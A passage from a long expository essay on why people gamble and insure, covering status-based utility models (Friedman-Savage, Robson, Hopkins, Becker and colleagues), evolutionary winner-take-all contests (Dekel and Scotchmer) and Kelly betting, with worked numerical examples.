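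In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed an explanation for why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They assumed that people maximize expected utility, with a utility curve that is concave at low wealth, convex over a middle range and concave again at high wealth. Someone on the lower concave part insures against falling further down it, and may also buy a lottery ticket whose prize would carry her across the convex part. Robson (1990) notes in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* that the theory needs the upper concave part to explain why lotteries offer several large prizes. If the curve kept getting steeper, ticket buyers would prefer one enormous prize.

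Friedman and Savage also suggested that each concave part corresponds to a social class, and the convex part to the passage between the two classes. A tenant farmer who earns a little more lives slightly more comfortably but is still a tenant. If he wins enough to buy the farm, his position in society changes, and the extra money is worth much more to him. Buschena and Zilberman (1992) turned this explanation into a formal model in *Risk Attitudes over Wealth under Discrete Status Levels*.

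Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that the curve predicts gambles people do not take. Someone in the middle of the convex part should welcome a coin toss that would leave him either rich or poor, yet people of middling wealth rarely look for such bets. Markowitz proposed that the bends in the curve move with each person's customary wealth. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson 2012) reports two related complaints, that the curve's shape is ad hoc and depends on absolute wealth. If the convex part runs from $50,000 to $100,000, for example, economic growth will eventually carry almost everyone past it, and the curve then predicts that almost no one will buy lottery tickets.

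In 1953 Friedman argued that the curve affects the distribution of income. People on the convex part keep gambling until wins or losses move them off it, so the middle of the distribution should thin out. On this view, some inequality results from gambles that people wanted to take, and preventing those gambles would make the gamblers worse off.

### How rank bends the curve

Robson's answer, in the working paper behind his 1992 article, is that wealth matters to people twice, once for what it buys and once for the rank it brings. If F(w) is the proportion of the population with less wealth than w, a person's utility is

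V(w) = U(w, F(w))

Robson half-jokingly suggests that people evolved to care about status because the caveman with the largest dead mammoth won dinner with the cavewoman who had the best table manners.

In the simplest case, utility is the sum of a concave function of wealth, u(w), and β times rank, where β measures how much rank matters. The curvature of utility is then

V″(w) = u″(w) + β·f′(w)

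Here f(w) is the population density at wealth w, and f′(w) is positive where density rises with wealth. The first term is always negative. The second is positive below the most common level of wealth, because a person there who wins a small bet overtakes more people than would overtake her if she lost. If β is large enough, the second term outweighs the first and she accepts fair gambles.

For example, suppose wealth ranges from 0 to 4, with a triangular density that peaks at 2. Let u(w) = ln w and β = 4. Below the peak, f′ is ¼ and V″ is 1 − 1/w², which is positive when w exceeds 1. Above the peak, f′ is −¼ and V″ is negative. Utility is therefore convex only between 1 and 2, a range that contains 37.5 per cent of the population. If β were 1 or less, utility would have no convex range and nobody would gamble.

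| Wealth | Fair gamble | Percentile after a loss | Percentile now | Percentile after a win | Utility without the gamble | Average utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Even chance of +0.5 or −0.5 | 12.5 | 28.1 | 50.0 | 1.530 | 1.597 |
| 3 | Even chance of +0.5 or −0.5 | 71.9 | 87.5 | 96.9 | 4.599 | 4.460 |
| 0.8 | Even chance of +0.25 or −0.25 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
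| 0.8 | One chance in ten of +1.35, otherwise −0.15 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 57.2 | 0.097 | 0.108 |

The person with 1.5 accepts the coin toss because a win would move her up 22 percentage points and a loss would move her down only 16. The person with 3 refuses because a loss would move her down 16 points and a win would move her up only 9.

The person with wealth of 0.8 behaves as Friedman and Savage described. Her wealth lies below the convex range, so she refuses a small coin toss, but she accepts a long-odds bet whose prize would move her past the middle of the distribution. If she also has a one in ten chance of losing 0.5 in a fire, insurance at a fair premium of 0.05 raises her expected utility from −0.029 to −0.006. After paying the premium she still wants the lottery ticket, which raises her expected utility to −0.004. These gains are small, and they assume fair prices. Real insurers charge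 more than the average loss and real lotteries pay out less than they take in, so she would need a stronger concern for rank to keep buying both.

The convex range also moves with the general level of wealth. If everyone's wealth doubles, the range in this example moves from 1–2 to 2–4 and still contains 37.5 per cent of the population. On a curve that depends on absolute wealth, the range would stay at 1–2 and contain only 9.4 per cent after the doubling.

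When utility is not a simple sum, Robson's formula has two more terms:

V″ = U_ww + 2U_wN·f + U_NN·f² + U_N·f′

N stands for rank, and the subscripts mark derivatives. The second term is positive if a higher rank makes money more enjoyable, and it grows with the density itself, so people in a crowded part of the distribution may gamble even if the density is no higher above them than below. The third term is positive if each step up the ranking is worth more than the last.

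These results depend on people caring how many others are ahead of them, not how far ahead they are. The economist Oded Stark uses a different measure, relative deprivation, which is the total amount by which richer people's wealth exceeds one's own, divided by the size of the population. Once a win has taken someone past a richer neighbour, winning more doesn't further reduce her deprivation with respect to that neighbour, so a fair gamble can never lower her average deprivation.

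Relative deprivation can still weaken her caution. Suppose she has wealth of 1 and her only neighbours have 2 and 3. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she will pay up to 0.13 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 0.5. If she also loses utility equal to her relative deprivation, she will pay only up to 0.08, because each extra unit of wealth also reduces her deprivation by the same amount until she catches up with a neighbour. She would accept some favourable gambles that she would otherwise refuse, but she would still refuse a fair one.

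### Why equality does not last

Robson calls a distribution of wealth stable if nobody in it wants to take a fair gamble. In the simple case, any distribution whose density falls steadily from the bottom to the top is stable, because a person who wins a gamble passes fewer people than would pass them if they lost. Robson calls such distributions pyramidal and thinks they may be typical of feudal societies. A nearly equal distribution is unstable, because its density has to rise very steeply somewhere.

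In the example above, suppose everyone has wealth of 2 and a rank of one-half, which gives each person a utility of 2.69. One of them finds a fair gamble with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.99. Winning would put her ahead of everyone else, so taking the gamble raises her expected utility to 4.65. Everyone else has the same opportunity, so wealth cannot stay equal.

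Ray and Robson built this instability into a model of economic growth. Each generation of a family inherits some wealth, may gamble with it, then consumes some and invests the rest for its children. Returns to investment diminish, so poorer families grow faster than richer ones and catch up. If nobody gambled, all families would end up with the same wealth and consumption, and people would then find bets like the one above irresistible.

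Ray and Robson prove that the economy instead settles into a steady state with gambling in every generation. All families invest the same amount and all children start equal, but people gamble with the money they have set aside for consumption. These gambles spread consumption out until utility, including the value of rank, rises in a straight line with consumption, so that a further gamble would neither help nor harm anyone. In the running example, where average consumption is 2, gambling spreads consumption between about 0.45 and 3.15. Nobody takes a bet that might lead outside that range, because utility is concave beyond it.

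This produces Friedman and Savage's curve with a straight middle section, without assuming anything about whether successive steps in rank become more or less valuable. However, nobody buys insurance in the steady state, because the only risks in the basic model are those people choose. Ray and Robson argue that people would insure against outside risks that threatened to push them beyond the range. They conjecture that the steady state would survive if some of these risks were small and uninsurable.

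Their result depends on the assumption that returns to investment diminish. They also examine an economy in which returns do not diminish and people care only about rank. In that economy, families' wealth does not converge, so a small gain in consumption never brings a large gain in rank, and there is an equilibrium in which nobody gambles.

The shape of the predicted distribution fits real economies less well. In the running example the median is 2.05, slightly above the average of 2, whereas in real economies the average usually exceeds the median. Ray and Robson say their model can produce an average above the median if higher steps in rank are worth more than lower ones, but this is the kind of assumption about preferences that the basic result avoids.

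### When gambling makes everyone worse off

One person can raise her average rank by gambling, but a whole population cannot, because the average rank is always one-half. In the running example, gambling reduces everyone's expected utility from 2.69 to 2.62, as much as a 7 per cent cut in consumption would. Everyone would benefit from a ban, yet if the ban lapsed, each person would start gambling again. Ray and Robson prove that the steady state is always inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would make everyone better off.

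A gamble harms other people if it raises the gambler's average rank and helps them if it lowers it. When the person in the table with wealth of 1.5 accepts her coin toss, her average percentile rises from 28.1 to 31.3, and others lose what she gains. If the person with 3 accepted his, his average percentile would fall from 87.5 to 84.4 and others would gain. Robson derives a tax on gambling that corrects for these effects. In the simple case, it falls on everyone below the most common level of wealth, and it can become a subsidy for richer gamblers. State lotteries, whose implicit tax falls most heavily on the poor, may therefore be less misguided than they look.

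Some gambling can be efficient if status makes consumption more enjoyable. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, assume that it does, partly because high-status people have access to clubs and friends that others lack. They also assume that a society's supply of status positions is fixed.

Suppose two people share 10 units of consumption, and only one can hold a high position. Utility is the square root of consumption in the ordinary position and twice that in the high one. If they start equal and do not gamble, whoever takes the high position must give up consumption to the other until neither envies the other. The person in the high position then consumes 2 units and the other consumes 8, which gives each a utility of 2.83. They can instead toss a coin for both the position and the larger share of consumption. If the winner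 consumes 8 units and the loser 2, their utilities are 5.66 and 1.41, an average of 3.54. Both prefer the coin toss, and a planner who wanted the highest total utility would choose the same division.

Becker and colleagues find that when there are many people and positions, a wide range of starting income distributions leads to the same final one. Gambling creates a minimum level of inequality, and if a government redistributes income to push inequality below that level, people gamble until it returns. Redistribution still makes people's prospects more equal, because poorer people enter the gambles with better odds.

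Becker and colleagues reach this efficient outcome by assuming that people buy status in a market. Someone who wants a higher position has to pay the person who gives it up. The market need not be explicit. People could rank one another by how much gold or how many diamonds they own, provided these goods are fixed in supply and have little other use. If people could make more of the status good, they would waste resources producing it.

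When status follows income rank, a range of starting distributions again leads to the same final one, but the winners of gambles do not compensate the people they overtake. Becker and colleagues conclude that inequality can then be greater or smaller than a planner would choose. Whether gambling for status is wasteful therefore depends on how a society awards status, which cannot be inferred from a utility curve fitted to lottery purchases.

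They also suggest that the market for status helps explain why measured incomes are more unequal in the United States than in Europe. Incomes have to cover the price of status where people buy it, but reflect only consumption where people inherit it. They do not test this conjecture against other explanations.

### The dispute over who gambles

Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and risk-taking behaviour*, reads the earlier models as predicting the most gambling in the middle of the wealth distribution and in equal societies. He finds both predictions hard to reconcile with the evidence, including a survey of 76 countries in which people in more unequal countries took more risks.

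Robson's description of who gambles fits his model only loosely. He places the gamblers in the lower half of the distribution, and cites data suggesting that poorer people spend a larger fraction of their wealth on lottery tickets. In the example with the triangular density, anyone with wealth between about 0.65 and 2.26 would accept some fair gamble. Only the poorest 5 per cent and the richest 38 per cent would refuse every fair gamble.

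Unlike the earlier models, Hopkins's own model distinguishes inequality in starting wealth from inequality in the rewards people compete for, such as positions of status or marriage partners. Each person divides her wealth between consumption and performance in the contest, such as conspicuous spending. People value performance only for the reward it brings, and they receive rewards in order of performance, as women find husbands in order of wealth in the marriage model by Cole and colleagues. Utility is concave in both consumption and rewards.

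In equilibrium, richer people perform better and receive better rewards. The incentive to gamble depends on how quickly the reward rises with wealth, which Hopkins writes as

S′(z) = g(z) / h(S(z))

Here g(z) is the density of people at wealth z, and h is the density of rewards at S(z), the reward a person with wealth z receives. If people are close together in wealth, g is high and someone who gains a little wealth overtakes many others. If rewards are far apart, h is low and overtaking each person raises the reward by more. More equal wealth and more unequal rewards therefore both encourage gambling.

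In Hopkins's worked example, wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5, and utility is the product of consumption and reward, raised to the power 0.4. When rewards range from 0.25 to 0.75, nobody gambles. When they range from 0.1 to 0.9, utility becomes convex for everyone with wealth below 2.44, the poorest 36 per cent. Someone with wealth of 1.5 then accepts a coin toss to win or lose 0.5, because it raises her expected utility from 0.498 to 0.508. With the narrower range of rewards, the same toss would lower it from 0.687 to 0.684.

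Hopkins calls such a person desperate. She may have plenty to live on, but she can expect only one of the worst rewards, so a better one is worth a great deal to her. He proves that the poorest will gamble if wealth and rewards have the same distribution, preferences treat consumption and rewards symmetrically, and utility takes one of two standard forms. They will also gamble if the lowest reward is bad enough. Neither result requires that the poor escape part of their losses through bankruptcy.

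Spreading out wealth has the opposite effect. If wealth ranges from 0.5 to 5.5 while rewards still range from 0.1 to 0.9, Hopkins's formula leaves only the poorest 9 per cent gambling. He says that nobody gambles in this case, but he is right about the direction of the effect.

The distinction also changes the conclusion about equality, because a stable distribution of wealth, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to gamble, can now approach complete equality as rewards become more equal. Ray and Robson's steady state does not allow this. In another of Hopkins's examples, average wealth is 0.5. If rewards range from 0.1 to 0.9, the most equal stable distribution of wealth runs from 0.06 to 0.94. If rewards range only from 0.4 to 0.6, it runs from 0.33 to 0.67.

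The same model can therefore predict either more or less risk-taking in unequal countries. If countries differ mainly in how unequal their rewards are, people in those with more unequal rewards will gamble more, and their gambling will make wealth more unequal. If countries differ mainly in how unequal starting wealth is, people in the more unequal ones will gamble less. Researchers cannot test the theory by correlating risk-taking with wealth inequality unless they also measure the rewards. Hopkins suggests marriage customs as a possible measure, because they change slowly and most people must take them as given. A society that allows a man several wives has more unequal rewards than one that enforces monogamy.

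Becker and colleagues add that lottery sales may be a poor guide to who likes risk. Richer people can gamble by starting a business or entering a risky profession. The average return on these gambles is often positive, while a lottery ticket loses money on average, so richer people have less use for lotteries even if they want risk as much as poorer people do. Ray and Robson also count opening a restaurant or trying to become a professional basketball player as gambles, but they concede that people may choose such careers because they overestimate their chances.

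### Explanations without a concern for rank

Thresholds can produce the same curve even if people never compare themselves with anyone. Buschena and Zilberman use "status" to mean any condition that changes in steps, including solvency, self-employment and owning land. In their model, more wealth raises the probability of reaching the next step, but a lender's policy and other things also affect it. If crossing the threshold is worth β and the probability of crossing it at wealth w is H(w), expected utility in the simplest case is u(w) + β·H(w). This is Robson's equation with the probability of crossing in place of rank. A family that needs a deposit for a house might therefore buy lottery tickets for the same mathematical reason as one that wants to overtake its neighbours.

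If the neighbours become richer while house prices stay the same, the range of wealth in which people gamble should move under Robson's theory but not under the threshold theory. The two theories are hard to tell apart if the neighbours' wealth drives up house prices, because the threshold then moves too.

In *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, Heller and Robson (2020) attribute the taste for long shots to heritable risk, in which children can inherit the outcome of a parent's gamble. For example, a parent who finds a successful foraging technique may pass it on, so later generations benefit too. Heller and Robson assume that luck is otherwise independent across families and that each family line occasionally gets a new random outcome.

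They illustrate it with a gamble that gives a birth rate of 5 per cent a year with probability one-tenth and zero otherwise, an average of 0.5 per cent. If children do not inherit their parents' luck, a large population of gamblers grows at 0.5 per cent a year. Now suppose children do inherit it, and every line draws again after τ years. The growth rate is then

(1/τ) · ln(0.9 + 0.1·e^(0.05τ))

The gamblers' growth rate is 0.8 per cent with a new draw every 20 years and 2.8 per cent with a new draw every 100 years. It is higher in the second case because the lucky lines multiply for longer and make up a growing part of the population. A type with a constant birth rate of 1 per cent would outgrow the gamblers in the first case but not in the second, even though its birth rate is twice their average.

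The effect is strongest for gambles with a small chance of a very good outcome. Heller and Robson assume that each extra unit of consumption raises fertility by less than the last, so selection still favours caution about most gambles. People therefore evolve to be generally careful but to like lottery tickets. Their taste for lottery tickets doesn't depend on having other people around or on how wealth is distributed among them. The explanation requires that good fortune lasted across generations in the past, and its strength depends on how long that good fortune lasted.

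Another evolutionary model, by Dave Mallpress and colleagues, concerns what psychologists call the fourfold pattern of risk preferences. *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?* illustrates the pattern with small sums. People tend to prefer a 1 per cent chance of winning $200 to a sure $2, but a sure $198 to a 99 per cent chance of winning $200. With losses, the preferences reverse. People tend to prefer a sure loss of $2 to a 1 per cent chance of losing $200, but a 99 per cent chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $198. Taking the 1 per cent chance of winning is like buying a lottery ticket, and accepting the sure loss of $2 is like buying insurance.

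Mallpress and colleagues simulated an animal living in fluctuating conditions, where present conditions help predict those in the near future. According to the University of Bristol's *Evolution explains when and why we gamble*, the best policy was sometimes to gamble and sometimes to play safe. By analogy, people whose wealth is growing quickly should protect it, while those in serious financial difficulty may have to take risks to escape. People with modest earnings or debts can have reason both to gamble on becoming rich and to insure against disaster. The policy works only when present conditions help predict future ones, so it does not help at roulette, where each spin is independent of the last.

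Hopkins's model and the model by Mallpress and colleagues both predict that people who are doing badly will gamble, but "doing badly" means something different in each. Hopkins's gambler is poor compared with her competitors, though she might be comfortable in absolute terms. In the model by Mallpress and colleagues, gambling depends on whether a person's own circumstances are good or bad, regardless of what other people have.

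*Foraging in a non-foraging task* reports two experiments in which participants chose between the same options in richer and poorer environments. They took more risks in the poorer ones. In an environment of intermediate richness, participants were more cautious if they had just come from a rich environment than if they had come from a poor one. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people gambled to recover what they had lost.

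## Which gambles survive when only the top competitor reproduces

The wealth threshold in Rubin and Paul's *An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk* (1979) is the income a man needs to attract a mate. In *What is the objective?* (2011), Collins explains that a man with one mate would need far more income to attract a second, and may lose the first if his income falls.

Suppose a man needs an income of 10 to attract one mate and 30 to attract a second. A safe job that pays 8 leaves him with none. A risky venture that pays 12 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise would cut his average income to 4.5 but give him a one-in-four chance of a mate. Once he has an income of 12, he should refuse an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 4. That gamble would raise his average income by 3, but he would still have only one mate if he won and none if he lost. Men in this model therefore gamble until they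 attract a mate and then become cautious.

The threshold in that example stays at 10 whatever other men earn. In Robson's *The evolution of attitudes to risk* (1996), women choose men by the share of wealth they would get, so a man's prospects depend on what other men have, and a rich man can attract several wives.

Suppose ten men have 1 unit of wealth each, a man's wives share his wealth equally, and ten women each look for the largest share. Every man then has one wife. One man now takes a fair gamble with a 27 per cent chance of leaving him with 2.1 units, and 0.6 units otherwise. If he wins, he can offer two wives 1.05 units each, which is more than any other man can offer, so he has two wives and another man has none. If he loses, he still has one wife, because she would get only 0.5 units as another man's second wife. He averages 1.27 wives. A fair gamble with longer odds, such as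 an 11 per cent chance of 4.1 units and 0.6 units otherwise, raises his average to 1.34.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, summarize Robson's result as showing that males who gamble at all choose very risky lotteries. They point out that Rubin and Paul did not explicitly model how a population changes over time. Dekel and Scotchmer do so for the extreme case in which only the winner of a contest reproduces.

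### Contests in pairs

Economists had long conjectured that winner-take-all contests such as patent races eliminate cautious competitors and leave only risk-takers. To examine this, Dekel and Scotchmer assume that each individual inherits a choice of one lottery from a fixed list. In every generation, a very large population splits at random into groups of m. Each member independently draws an outcome from its lottery. The member with the highest outcome has m offspring, who all inherit its lottery, and the others have none. If several members tie for the highest outcome, each is equally likely to win.

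Each group exactly replaces itself, so a type can gain share only by winning more than its share of contests. Dekel and Scotchmer call a lottery favoured if, in every mixed group where k of the m members hold it, the probability that one of those k wins exceeds k/m. They prove that a favoured lottery spreads from any starting share until almost everyone holds it.

They illustrate the condition with three lotteries that all pay 1 on average:

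| Lottery | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Sure payoff | Always 1 |
| Likely gain | 1.5 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 |
| Long shot | 2.5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.25 |

In groups of two, selection favours the likely gain over the sure payoff because individuals who take it beat those who don't in two contests out of three. If the two types start equal in number, half of all pairs contain one of each. Those who take the likely gain win two-thirds of these mixed contests and every contest in which both competitors take it, so their share rises from 50 to 58 per cent in one generation.

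The long shot beats the sure payoff only one time in three, so its share falls from 50 to 42 per cent. It eventually disappears, while the other gamble spreads, even though both are riskier than the sure payoff. In a pair, a competitor only needs to beat one rival, and winning by a wide margin brings no extra offspring. Selection therefore favours a gamble that usually pays slightly more than the sure payoff, even if it occasionally pays nothing.

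The long shot beats the likely gain with probability 5/9. It wins whenever it pays 2.5, which has a probability of 1/3, and also when it pays 0.25 and the likely gain pays nothing, which has a probability of 2/9. But the likely gain beats the lottery that beats the long shot, so each lottery beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

No fixed utility function can produce this cycle, because anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility and prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Robson's rule for independent risks still applies: selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. But the expected offspring from a lottery now depends on which lotteries rivals hold.

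If all three types are present, their shares stay constant when 3/7 of the population hold the likely gain, 3/7 the long shot and 1/7 the sure payoff. Dekel and Scotchmer did not check whether this mixture is stable, and under their equation it is unstable. A small departure from it grows by about 0.8 per cent per generation, while the three types gain share in turn, in cycles of about 50 generations. In a finite population, these widening swings would eventually eliminate one type, and the stronger of the remaining two would then take over.

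### Larger groups and the best outcomes

Group size changes which gambles succeed. A lone long shot in a group of sure payoffs wins one time in three, whatever the size of the group. That is a better result in a larger group, where each member's equal share of the wins is smaller. A lone sure payoff among long shots wins only if all the long shots fail, which is less likely in a larger group.

| Group size | Equal share of wins | Lone long shot wins | Lone sure payoff wins | Result |
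|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% | Sure payoff takes over |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% | Sure payoff takes over |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 29.6% | Mixture, with about 72% long shots |
| 5 | 20% | 33.3% | 19.8% | Long shot takes over |
| 10 | 10% | 33.3% | 2.6% | Long shot takes over |

In groups of four, the long shot and the sure payoff each do better than average when rare, so neither can eliminate the other. In groups of five, the long shot wins more than its share however many members hold it. It also beats the likely gain, so the cycle disappears. But its advantage over the sure payoff is small once sure payoffs are rare. Their share then falls by only about 1 per cent per generation, compared with about three-quarters in groups of ten.

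The group size that matters depends on the odds. In groups of m, selection favours the sure payoff of 1 over any gamble that reaches its top outcome with probability below 1/m and otherwise pays less than 1. In groups of 100, a ticket with one chance in 200 of paying 200 would disappear. Dekel and Scotchmer note that they can construct similar cycles for any group size by choosing long enough odds.

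For any given list of lotteries, however, sufficiently large groups favour the one with the best chances of a very high outcome. Dekel and Scotchmer call this tail dominance. One lottery tail-dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed each level above some threshold, and more likely to exceed at least one of them. When each lottery has only a few possible outcomes, the one with the higher best outcome tail-dominates. If the best outcomes are equal, the lottery more likely to deliver that outcome tail-dominates, and if those probabilities are also equal, the comparison moves to the next-best outcome.

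Dekel and Scotchmer prove that if one lottery tail-dominates all the others on the list, it takes over once groups exceed some size. With enough competitors, the winning score almost certainly falls in the range where the tail-dominant lottery has the better chances. The lotteries' chances at lower scores hardly matter, because those scores almost never win.

This supports a limited version of the old conjecture. A mean-preserving spread makes a lottery riskier, and the riskier version tail-dominates the original, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, so selection in large groups favours it. Dekel and Scotchmer state the result without requiring equal averages, but it needs that condition. For example, every risk-averse person prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, but the sure 1 does not tail-dominate the sure 2.

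Tail dominance also ranks some very poor gambles highly, and a tiny change in a gamble can reverse its ranking. A coin toss between 0 and 1 ranks below a sure 1. But if the toss pays 1.01 with a probability of 1 per cent, 1 with a probability of 49 per cent and 0 otherwise, it ranks above the sure 1, although it still pays only about half as much on average. Such a reversal matters only in groups large enough for the rare outcome to occur regularly. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 3, with nothing otherwise, tail-dominates a sure 2.9, but selection favours it only in groups of about 17 million or more.

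The ranking can also fail to identify a winner between two lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, because the lead may keep switching between them as outcomes get higher. Dekel and Scotchmer leave open what selection would favour in that case.

### One contest for the whole population

Dekel and Scotchmer find that a single contest among everyone supports risk-taking less reliably than many separate contests do, even though the single contest has the largest possible group.

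In this version, one winner produces all n members of the next generation. Each offspring has a small probability of mutating and choosing the other lottery. Without mutation, the first winner's type would last forever. If mutation is rare enough, the population usually consists of a single type, which changes only when a mutant wins.

Suppose one lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal chances, and another pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. The first is never worse and sometimes better. When competition happens within separate groups, the first lottery takes over because it wins more than its share of the groups in which nobody draws a 2. With ten members per group, only about one group in a thousand has no 2, but there are so many groups that luck in the tied contests averages out and the small advantage accumulates.

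In a single contest among 1,000 competitors, someone will almost certainly draw a 2, and one of those who did wins at random. A mutant with the worse lottery is just as likely to draw a 2 as one with the better lottery. Each type can therefore displace the other about equally easily, and each makes up the population about half the time.

Dekel and Scotchmer argue that the difference comes from the scale of competition, not from mutation or a finite population. In a single contest, one winner's luck determines the fate of its whole type. This resembles the shared risk of good and bad winters in the earlier examples, even though each competitor draws independently.

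A riskier lottery can have an advantage here without taking over completely. Suppose the safer lottery pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of one-quarter, one-half and one-quarter, and the riskier one pays 0 or 2 with equal chances. Both average 1. A mutant with the riskier lottery is twice as likely to draw a 2 as a mutant with the safer one, and it then ties with half as many rivals, so it is four times as likely to win. The riskier type dominates the population about 80 per cent of the time, and a larger population does not bring this figure closer to 100 per cent.

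Dekel and Scotchmer use a stronger condition to guarantee near-complete success. A lottery must have some chance of an outcome higher than the best its rival can produce. The long shot meets this condition against the sure payoff. In a population of 100, a lone long shot among sure payoffs wins one contest in three, while a lone sure payoff among long shots wins less than once in 10¹⁷ contests. The long shot can therefore take over the population easily and is almost impossible to displace. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in a large population with a suitably low mutation rate, the type that meets this condition prevails almost all the time. Adding noise to every outcome of a lottery, including the highest, produces a new lottery that meets the condition against the original.

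### How much depends on the rules of the contest

The results are sensitive to how much the runner-up receives. Suppose the two highest scorers in each group of five reproduce equally. A lone long shot among sure payoffs draws 2.5 one time in three but then leaves only half the offspring, so its expected share is one-sixth, below the equal share of one-fifth. A lone sure payoff among long shots has an expected share of 30 per cent, because it reproduces unless at least two rivals are lucky. Selection therefore favours the sure payoff in groups of five, where it disappears if only the winner reproduces.

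Competitors can still have reason to gamble when there are prizes below first place. In Hopkins's model of a contest with many ranked rewards, people at the bottom gamble to escape the worst reward. He offers the model as an evolutionary explanation of risk-taking by young, low-ranked males. In Dekel and Scotchmer's model, by contrast, competitors can gain only by finishing first.

Dekel and Scotchmer also assume that losing has no further consequences, so a competitor who finishes second leaves no more offspring than one who dies in the attempt. Suppose instead that contests take place every season, and that a male who takes a long shot and draws the low outcome dies. In groups of five where few males take the long shot, a male who takes it can expect one-third of a win in the first season, compared with one-fifth for a male who takes the sure payoff. Over three seasons, the gambler can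 expect only 0.48 wins because he will probably die early, while the cautious male can expect 0.6. Caution can therefore produce more wins if a male has enough chances to compete.

The costs of competing can also weaken selection. Dekel and Scotchmer describe a model by Karl Wärneryd in which contestants use up the value of the prize fighting over it. Many attitudes to risk can then survive together. In the unusual cases where only one survives, it is the one closest to risk neutrality.

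The assumption of faithful inheritance matters most when one type has only a small advantage. With faithful inheritance, the long shot should eliminate the sure payoff in groups of five. But if 1 per cent of offspring choose between the two at random, about 6 per cent of the population still holds the sure payoff in the long run. If 10 per cent choose at random, the figure is about 21 per cent. Sexual reproduction would complicate inheritance further, since a winner's offspring also inherit genes from their other parent.

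A harder problem is that Dekel and Scotchmer's result assumes a fixed list of lotteries. They still interpret it as the evolution of preferences, because selection could find the best choice from each list that occurs often enough. They acknowledge that this would not work if there were too many lists, but suggest that individuals may distinguish only a finite number because their senses are limited.

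An individual who faces a new list of gambles needs a more general rule, but a simple taste for long shots would not be enough. In groups of five, that taste leads to the right choice when the long shot succeeds one time in three, but the wrong one when it succeeds one time in ten. A successful rule would have to account for both the odds and the number of rivals.

Pulcu (2017), in *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population*, simulated selection with gambles that changed every generation. In one set of simulations, 15 types competed in each of 10,000 environments. A risk-neutral type came to dominate in about half of the environments and a risk-seeking type in 48 per cent. When Pulcu increased the number of types to 480, a risk-seeking type did best on average.

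Risk-seeking can therefore spread without a fixed list, but these simulations do not test Dekel and Scotchmer's mechanism, because reproduction was not winner-take-all. The agents also made random mistakes, though fewer when one option seemed much better than the other. Convex utility can exaggerate the difference between large rewards, so the risk-seeking agents may have succeeded partly because they chose more consistently. Consistent with this explanation, the risk-neutral type did better when Pulcu made the agents' choices less random.

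Dekel and Scotchmer call their evidence for applying the model to humans "at best indirect". They would need to show that some animal behaviour corresponds to human risk-taking, that animals inherit it genetically, and that humans inherited the relevant genes from ancestors who competed in this way. They cite vervet monkeys that differ in their willingness to approach strangers and new food, and a study that linked pathological gambling to disturbances in a brain-chemical system. That link does not show that the behaviour is inherited, because experience can also affect brain chemistry. One of the animal experiments they cite found that rats were averse to risk.

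Dekel and Scotchmer's examples of male competition include elephant seals, lions and baboons, in which a few high-ranking males father many of the young. They accept that in none of these species does a single male father the whole next generation, and suggest that dominance hierarchies are closer to contests in small groups. But their model gives the least support for a general taste for risk when groups are small. To predict which gambles these males should take, a researcher would need to know how many rivals each male faces and how often each available gamble succeeds.

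## Betting to beat a rival and betting for long-run growth

Each competitor in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests draws once from a lottery with fixed odds and payoffs. Investors and gamblers can usually bet many times and choose how much to stake each time. The stake that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run can differ from the one that gives them the best chance of beating a rival.

### The stake that maximizes growth

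Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a gambler can bet on heads at even money, so she wins or loses whatever she stakes. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth on every toss, each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series she wins about 60 per cent of the tosses, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per toss by about

g(f) = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f)

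The slope of this curve is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when f is 0.2. Her wealth therefore grows fastest if she stakes 20 per cent of it each time. This is Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, derives the general formula. If a bet returns r times the stake with probability p and nothing otherwise, the Kelly stake is (pr − 1)/(r − 1). Here p is 0.6 and r is 2, which again gives 20 per cent.

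| Stake on each toss | Average gain per toss | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 450 |
| 20% | 4% | 749 |
| 40% | 8% | 78 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

A gambler who wanted the highest average wealth would stake everything on each toss. After ten tosses, she would have a 99.4 per cent chance of having lost everything. The average would be high only because of the remaining 0.6 per cent chance that she would have 1,024 times her starting wealth.

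The same mathematics applies to the white and dark animals described earlier. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains that biologists often model a lineage as a gambler at a horse race who divides her money among the horses, each of which stands for a possible environment. Kelly's rule in such a race is to bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. If seven winters in ten are snowy, the fastest-growing type therefore turns white with 70 per cent probability.

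Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, so someone with logarithmic utility would also choose it for a single bet. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that logarithmic utility is only one of many possible tastes, and that people with other tastes have no reason to adopt it. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* similarly argues that maximizing long-run growth is much easier to justify in population biology than in investment. An investor may reasonably give up growth for safety, but types in a population that do so lose out in the long run, as Sinn proved.

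### One toss left

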